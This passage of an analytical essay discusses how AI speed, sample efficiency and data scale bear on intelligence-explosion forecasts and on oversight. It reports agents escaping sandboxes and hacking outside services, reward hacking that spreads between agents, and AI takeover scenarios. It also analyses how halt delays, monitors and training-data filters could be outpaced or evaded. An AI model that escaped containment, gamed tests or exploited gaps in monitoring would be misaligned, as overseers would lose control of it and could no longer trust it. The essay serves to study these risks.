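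These numbers are very speculative. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work, and he chose this mix of copies, speed and rank as one plausible option among many. He prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, with a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold rise in effective compute. He bases this partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. For the game of Go, the figure appears to be two to four.

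Beyond the human range, the choice of scale greatly changes the result. Starting from the best person in a profession of two million, a thousandfold rise on the rank scale produces someone as rare as the best of 8,000 such professions. On the other scale, it adds 3.6 standard deviations and produces someone as rare as the best of about 50 billion such professions.

Neither scale measures sample efficiency. Two systems could rank equally in a profession even if one had needed a million times as much practice, and the difference might not show until the profession changed.

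### A loop that speeds up or fades

Greenblatt's millionfold year would require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the next round of research, and progress accelerates without more hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone could run 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 an AI agent uses on research problems that take it up to eight hours.

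Even 20 million researchers might not keep progress accelerating, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β,

where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) how quickly ideas get harder. After full automation, better software means proportionally more labour, so the growth rate varies with A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

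Historical data from three branches of AI research give an average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If the doublings continued forever, they would add up to less than 19 months, so the formula implies infinite progress by then. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because some problems must be solved one step at a time and hardware has a top speed. How far the loop could run is a separate guess, and in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author agreed that the range for this limit should have been much wider.

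The estimate of λ also looks too high. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months instead of 17. The value of r may also be below 1, since the 90 percent range includes such values in two of the three branches and runs from 0.38 to 2.71 in one of them.

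The formula also allows enough copies to make up for any lack of quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. (This efficiency concerns computing, not examples.)

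Both have to grow fast enough for an explosion. By his formula, if AI could do half of the tasks, unlimited copies would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. This limit is less strict than Amdahl's law, since people can move to the tasks that remain. If AI could do more tasks but each copy still needed as much compute, the same chips would have to cover more work.

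In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time. Capability probably grows fast enough, but efficiency is borderline, with an estimated return of 1.07, just above the required 1. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mainly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

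Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if thinking is a poor enough substitute for experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. Software progress could then explode only if it would also have exploded with a constant number of human researchers. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed because it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

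Past growth in hardware may also have inflated estimates of r. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so part of the gain that researchers credit to algorithms comes from extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the bias is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one. But in his example, which uses invented numbers, correcting for the bias reduces a yearly efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. A correction of that size would reduce Tadepalli's r of 1.07 to about 0.8.

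### Three kinds of missing data

None of these formulas includes data as a separate input. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether a shortage of data could stop the loop, and distinguishes three kinds. Developers can lack quantity (more of what they already have, such as encyclopedia articles), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (examples of skills that their data doesn't show at all). For example, data that includes only finished financial spreadsheets doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

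Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem during the intelligence explosion. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Coverage is a bigger problem because of how AI systems would reach human-level research ability. Forethought dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It expects the systems to be numerous, fast and well read at that point, but still worse than people at learning from few examples.

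Such systems would owe their skill to the enormous amount that humans have written about current methods. They understand the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and could not have learned it as well from the original paper. When they invent something equally important, no such material will exist, so they may understand their own invention less well than human researchers would. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". The systems could write a large and varied set of examples or become better learners, but either would slow them down.

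Data quality becomes a problem once AI systems surpass human experts. Until then, developers can improve the data by filtering out bad text, paying specialists to demonstrate their work, and turning existing software into practice tasks. These methods can only make the data as good as the best human work. To go further, an AI system has to produce better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual and then training on the results. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

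Forethought concludes that these problems would slow the explosion without stopping it, and that they are unlikely to make it take more than twice as long.

### When a handicap stops the acceleration

If each step takes 76 percent as long as the one before, making every step 50 percent longer doesn't change that ratio. With Chan and colleagues' figures, doubling the length of every step would stretch the 17 months to 34, but progress would still accelerate.

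This holds only if the handicap stays roughly the same size. If it grew by about 31 percent with each doubling of software quality, it would cancel the acceleration. Forethought argues that the handicap wouldn't grow, because every new technique is equally undocumented when it first appears. But techniques build on one another. A system working on its fifth undocumented invention has to understand the previous four, and less and less of the human literature applies. The handicap could also shrink, since any improvement in learning from few examples makes the next invention easier to master. Forethought's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on learning improving early enough.

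It also assumes that data quality can keep improving. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much past progress came from better data. They took one published training recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

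On a logarithmic scale, the models account for about a third of the total gain. If r is 1.4 with both kinds of progress, it would fall to about 0.5 without the data gains, and the explosion would die out. To keep r above 1, data gains would need to continue at nearly 60 percent of their past rate for the same growth in research effort. This is only an illustration, because the estimate of r comes from other data. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to absorb bad text along with good.

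Greenblatt observes that automated researchers could make many such data improvements just by testing them, which favours a faster research loop. But filtering can only bring a collection closer to the best text already in it. So the work that automated researchers could speed up most easily will stop yielding gains once the data matches the best human text, unless synthetic data can replace filtering.

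### What changed Patel's mind

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel was concerned about how much data models need. He also wasn't sure that they had become much better at learning during training in recent years, because developers had mostly given them more and better data. Even training by reward depends on data, since a model has to produce a correct answer some of the time before a program can reward it. This is one reason developers buy so many expert demonstrations.

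Patel found further support in how quickly competitors catch up, with open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can collect a model's answers and copy much of what it learned, but not the private methods used to train it. Patel argued that catching up should have been harder if those methods were responsible for most of the progress.

AI companies hoped to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Patel left open whether the automated researchers could solve it.

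By November Patel thought they probably could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because he had seen in mathematics how much models could achieve by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields, without becoming efficient learners. He notes that a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that the model solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

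Patel expects the same strengths to matter even more in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants a method that works, while mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. His example is the transformer, which a friend at an AI company thinks researchers could have invented two years earlier.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. According to Patel, METR concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines a different measure, how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen material from OpenAI's own code. The models' log loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven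 times as fast.

Both findings fit Patel's forecast, but neither shows that the loop can sustain itself. A software intelligence explosion has to continue without more chips, but better predictions can also come from more computing power or more relevant training data.

### A slower forecast

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI systems will use a fixed stock of chips and real data so much more efficiently that progress becomes self-reinforcing through many orders of magnitude. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher probability.

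Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency will then "melt away relatively quickly". Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.

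Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the gap between their dates suggests. Suppose the explosion would bring full automation within three years, and other routes would take much longer. Someone who gives the explosion a 20 percent chance will have a median date among the slow outcomes, while someone who gives it a 55 percent chance will have a median date among the fast ones. A 35-percentage-point difference in the probability of one mechanism can therefore move the median by more than a decade.

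Erdil's forecast has also moved closer. In April 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. 2040 is much sooner, although that forecast is for full automation, which isn't exactly the same milestone.

### Can a poor learner invent a good one?

The faster forecasts, and Forethought's conclusion about data, depend on whether systems that learn inefficiently can invent an efficient learner. In principle they can, because an inventor doesn't need the abilities of its invention. Evolution had no insight and needed an immense number of trials, but it produced brains that learn from a few examples.

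AI companies could search far more deliberately, provided they can measure how well a new method learns. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's November essay, objected that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist. Researchers could time how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Wu's objection is serious for skills such as judgment, but less serious for learning speed, because unfamiliar games test it fairly well.

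A method that learned quickly from digital tasks would probably also work on other tasks. Forethought points out that a trained chess program can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now also processes images and controls robots.

The inventors also don't need to redesign training from scratch. Models already learn small games efficiently in context. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to greatly improve this ability, especially if models can store what they learn as internal representations instead of words. Practice on synthetic examples could also help.

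The main argument against this is that the search may take more time and computing than an AI company has. Evolution's success shows only that such a search can work. To test a learning method, researchers have to train something with it, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Small tests take less time and computing, but some methods that look good in small models don't help large ones. The laboratory methods that save the most data also use far more computing, which a software intelligence explosion can't add. The systems would first have to free up computing by making other work more efficient.

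The paradigm tax also makes the search for an efficient learner harder. If such a learner needs a radically new design, current systems will have little human writing to guide them and will have to learn from their own few experiments, which is what they are worst at. If known methods need only a series of improvements, the systems can rely on their speed, numbers and wide reading, as they did in mathematics.

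Past trends don't show which is more likely. Estimates of r mostly measure how much computing power researchers have saved, and Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. A company could therefore go through a software intelligence explosion and end up with billions of cheap, fast copies that still need far more examples than a person does to learn.

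How quickly AI could spread to other work depends on how efficiently it learns from experience. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their work for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience in every occupation. That would be more than enough for a system that learned as efficiently as a person, but a system that needed a thousand times as much experience would learn only about as much as a person does in four months on the job.

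*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. To achieve this, AI systems that need a lot of data to learn would also have to master work in laboratories and factories, where data comes in far more slowly than in a data centre.

Researchers could test the disputed step on a small scale by giving AI systems a fixed collection of text, a fixed number of chips and no human help, and asking them to design learners that need less data. Kokotajlo's forecast would look much stronger if each generation of learners designed the next and the data savings kept growing, while Erdil's would look much stronger if the savings levelled off after a few generations.

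## What each kind of advantage means for danger and oversight

If AI systems gain a large advantage over people, the danger will depend partly on the kind of advantage. A system can do harm because a person misuses it, or because it pursues goals its operators didn't intend. Many safeguards against both are based on the assumption that people can react in time, that failed attempts will give a warning, or that dangerous knowledge is hard to get. Speed, sample efficiency and data scale weaken different assumptions.

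### Ten hours in 35 seconds

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached the public internet from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

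OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes several layers of defence, including sandboxes, tests of a model's behaviour and close monitoring. The company has also built a central system for stopping jobs. According to its *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system goes down.

With a speed-up of 1,000, an AI would do nearly ten hours of thinking in those 35 seconds. The table compares this with the delays in September. It includes speed-ups of 10 and 100 because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives that range for powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

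| Delay | Thinking time at 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order to stop (35 seconds) | 6 minutes | 58 minutes | 9.7 hours |
| First message to acknowledged alert (15 minutes) | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 10 days |
| First message to stop, September (2 hours 42 minutes) | 27 hours | 11 days | 16 weeks |

A capable person can plan a good deal in ten hours, but carrying out the halt is a small part of the delay. If someone at OpenAI had ordered a halt as soon as staff acknowledged the September alert, and the new system had taken its full 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for 15 minutes and 35 seconds. An instant halt would have shortened that by only 4 percent.

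A system can do damage only by acting, and Amodei notes that the physical world and other software may respond slowly. If each exchange with another computer takes a tenth of a second, even the fastest mind needs 35 seconds to make 350 exchanges in a row. A mind sped up 1,000 times would have the equivalent of 100 seconds to think during each one. A human intruder who thought as long about every step would need about ten hours for the same 350 exchanges.

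Speed therefore adds most to harm that happens entirely inside computers. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A hostile system much faster than people would have reason to prefer digital attacks, because physical ones would involve long waits during which someone might notice.

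People also can't read fast enough to supervise such systems directly. One copy running at an ordinary speed today writes enough to occupy 14 readers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. More than 60 million people would have to read for eight hours a day to get through that much text, so another program has to do most of the reading. TechSpot reports estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models use.

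It is harder to decide whether the monitor should be able to stop a job without asking anyone. If the monitor wrongly flags one session in 10,000, and a company runs a million sessions a day, automatic halts would interrupt 100 harmless jobs daily. Asking a person first avoids most of these interruptions, but a system sped up 1,000 times gets the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to think for every minute the person spends deciding. Stock exchanges, where a crash can be over in a second and a half, already use automatic trading halts.

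Lawmakers have mostly proposed leaving the decision with people. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails. The company that made a model may not control all of those data centres.

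### Fewer failures to give a warning

A system that learns slowly has to fail many times before it succeeds, and people may notice. If they notice each failure with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all N failures is

(1 − q)^N.

Suppose monitors have a 1 percent chance of noticing each failure. A system that fails 1,000 times before it succeeds has about a 0.004 percent chance of escaping notice. With 100 failures the chance is 37 percent, and with ten it is 90 percent. A hundredfold gain in sample efficiency can therefore make a system that would almost certainly be noticed likely to escape notice. These figures assume that each failure is detected independently, but in practice a monitor that recognises a method once may recognise it every time. A system could also practise in a simulation, where outsiders would see no failures.

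A sample-efficient system would make fewer exploratory attempts than today's systems and cope better when a plan went wrong. Its ability to learn from few examples would also make tests before release less reliable, because a model that failed a test of dangerous knowledge might pass it after a user pasted a manual into the prompt. Current models already learn small games in context in fewer moves than people do, so testers need to measure how quickly a model improves as well as what it can do when tested.

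Another safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Suppose a collection of text contains 50,000 documents about making some weapon, and a filter removes 99 percent of them. A learner that needs 1,000 such documents can't master the subject from the 500 that remain, but a learner that needs only five can. To stop the second learner, the filter would have to miss fewer than one document in 10,000.

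The system might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. This forerunner of AlphaZero also learned without human games, and it surpassed every human Go player in three days. But the rules of Go gave the program all the information it needed. If the only evidence on how a virus behaves comes from experiments, a system without the results has to repeat the experiments. Withholding data therefore protects best when discovering the missing facts would be slow or easy to notice, and much less in mathematics and programming.

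Sample efficiency could also make a system safer. An efficient learner would need fewer accidents to learn caution, and a single correction might be enough if the system accepted it.

### A specialist in everything

Anyone planning a complicated crime usually needs accomplices with different skills, and any of them may reveal the plan. A system that has read widely in every field makes some accomplices unnecessary. The researcher in charge of the attack on HAWK, for example, wasn't an expert on lattices. That was legitimate research, but a criminal could make up for missing expertise in the same way.

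Broad knowledge also makes it harder to tell which information is dangerous. Documents that are harmless on their own can be dangerous when someone combines them, much as Swanson combined articles on fish oil and blood circulation. A filter that checks each document separately can't catch this kind of danger, and neither can a monitor that checks each question separately.

Knowledge of people is useful for fraud and manipulation. Models can already guess a writer's age or home town from ordinary forum posts. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that a medical chatbot could adapt its advice using what it had learned from all its other patients, and that it might have more patients than even the most experienced professional. A fraudster's chatbot could learn from its earlier victims in the same way.

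Copies that share information can also pick up each other's bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade every way of passing that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

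When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent cheated if it included an accepted cheat, and 4 percent if it held only honest work. One accepted cheat was often enough to make agents cheat. With GPT-4.1, adding one to a record that had none raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can also learn a working method from any cheat in the record, even a rejected one. If so, a reviewer should remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as marking them.

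Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 percent were cheating by the end of the third round.

But the habit was short-lived. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment, a new agent given only an earlier agent's notes cheated little more than usual. The models' parameters never changed, so the habit existed only in the text the agents could see. It could last much longer if a company trained its next model on work that included accepted cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

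Copies are also poor monitors of one another if they share blind spots. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a thousand monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as reliable as two independent ones.

### Whether one advantage is enough

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority in only one or two dimensions may give an AI a decisive advantage over humanity. They write that human groups have repeatedly dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. They expect an AI's advantages to be much larger, and point out that even small ones can compound quickly.

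Hernán Cortés had steel weapons and horses when he conquered Mexico, but he also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large number of the defenders. Better technology mattered, but it might not have been enough without the allies and the disease.

Today's language models are a stronger reason for doubt. They have read thousands of times more than any person and write dozens of times faster, but they don't have a decisive advantage over humanity. One or two large advantages are therefore not enough for a system with serious weaknesses elsewhere. The argument is more convincing for a system that far exceeds people in one or two ways and roughly matches them in everything else.

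MIRI expects such systems because it sees no sign that machines would lose their speed once they matched the best scientists. It also expects them to pass human level quickly. In Go, AI took about a year to go from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that the pace matters a great deal. If systems about as good as people at programming, research and computer security exist for several years first, wildly superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world, where people could, for example, use the earlier systems for defence.

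Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could be dangerous without superhuman minds. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes it takes far more computing to train a human-level system than to run one. By his estimate, the computers that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the size of the world's working-age population.

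Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the copies but wouldn't stop them, because they could earn money, win human allies and obtain computers their operators didn't control. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. He also doesn't expect a balance of power between companies or countries to help if AI systems everywhere cooperate against people.

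Karnofsky assumes this cooperation and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. His number of copies may also be too high for a single company today. Chan and colleagues estimate about 20 million automated researchers for OpenAI, though that is still roughly ten times the size of the US armed forces.

The assumption that the copies are human-level is less certain than their number. A system might match people at familiar work because it has read so much about it, and still learn badly from new experience. It would then be at a disadvantage in a conflict, because opponents change their methods and there is no written guide to the situation, and a hundred million copies could all make the same mistake.

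### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) disagree with both arguments. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think the quantity to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, not better brains. Because AI is also a tool, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and don't think AI is more intelligent than such people in any useful sense.

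*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to adapt before they can use it well. It gives the example of factories, which took 40 years to become more productive with electricity because their owners had to redesign them. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, argued that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they have power in the real world. Such a slow change would leave time for ordinary safeguards, such as limiting what each system can access.

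AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* replies that companies are not so careful. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update. Grok's developer took it offline briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on trusting its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption was about high-stakes uses, so this example doesn't refute it. OpenAI's incidents are a bigger problem for them because the July and September escapes began in the company's own research systems, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented them.

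Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If trained people are already close to the limit of performance at these tasks, even an enormous advantage in speed or reading would add little power. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, predicts that evidence will overturn both claims. The forecasting prediction still held in summer 2026, when the best AI systems and professional forecasters performed about equally well.

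### Persuasion in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI moved their ratings by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3.

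In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded in less than a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The team then coached the debaters and limited the AI to about their length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. It did show that a machine can get a superhuman result by writing more and faster, even if its writing is no better word for word.

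The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted each type of persuader's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. A misused system could therefore be very persuasive without being accurate.

These results show that the limit on persuasion in a single conversation is well above the human level. They don't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because supporting a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly goes against a person's own interests. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later.

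Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

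The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have been equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, though the smaller one could be due to chance. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the topic mentioned, and the researchers had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise this to 60 percent.

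Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. But the chatbot raised the subject only in passing, at most once per session, and the effect of earlier mentions had time to fade, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

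The two studies support the distinction between ability and power. AI can argue better than experts, but a chatbot doesn't control what its users want to talk about. But a small effect could still matter if one company's chatbot reached enough people. A real shift of one percentage point among 50 million voters would change 500,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

The limits on covert persuasion also do little to protect the people who oversee AI. An auditor who questions a system about its own conduct has chosen the topic and will read long answers about it, and AI was most persuasive under these conditions. Auditors could reduce the risk by limiting the length of answers, or by checking records of what the system did instead of asking it.

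### The most dangerous combinations

The earlier formula for learning time, T = N × (t_think + t_world), shows how the advantages combine. Suppose an intruder has to learn how an unfamiliar computer system works. A person would think for a minute before each attempt, and the system would take a tenth of a second to respond.

| Speed of thought | 1,000 attempts needed | 10 attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
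| Human speed | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 times human speed | 160 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

With only speed or only sample efficiency, the intruder would still be learning when a 35-second halt took effect. With both, it would finish in 1.6 seconds and leave few failures for a monitor to notice. For digital attacks, the two together are therefore much more dangerous than either alone.

Thinking faster doesn't shorten physical experiments. If a designer needed 1,000 week-long experiments, one after another, to develop a weapon, the work would take about 19 years however fast it thought. A designer that could learn enough from ten experiments would need ten weeks. Sample efficiency and data scale probably matter most here. Data scale helps because published results can replace some experiments.

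Today's systems mainly combine data scale with speed and large numbers of copies. This combination is most dangerous in fields such as computer security, where an attacker can try many known ideas and check each one quickly. Because these systems learn inefficiently from new experience, defenders can gain an advantage by creating conditions that no text describes and changing those conditions often. Frequent changes would help much less against a system that also learned efficiently.

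### What a system wants

Speed, sample efficiency and data scale affect how well a system can pursue its goals, but they don't determine what those goals are. Nearly ten hours of thinking during a 35-second halt is a threat only if the system uses the time against its operators, and a system that accepted correction might use it to save its work. Training on more data doesn't guarantee better goals either, because a system can learn what people value and use that knowledge to manipulate them.

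MIRI argues that superintelligent systems built with anything like current methods are very likely to have the wrong goals. Its conclusion that human extinction is the likely result depends on this argument as well as on the systems' abilities.

Vaid's experiments give a small example of models behaving differently when given the same opportunity. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat as the other models, but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. Models from the same maker don't always behave this well, however. In another team's experiment, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
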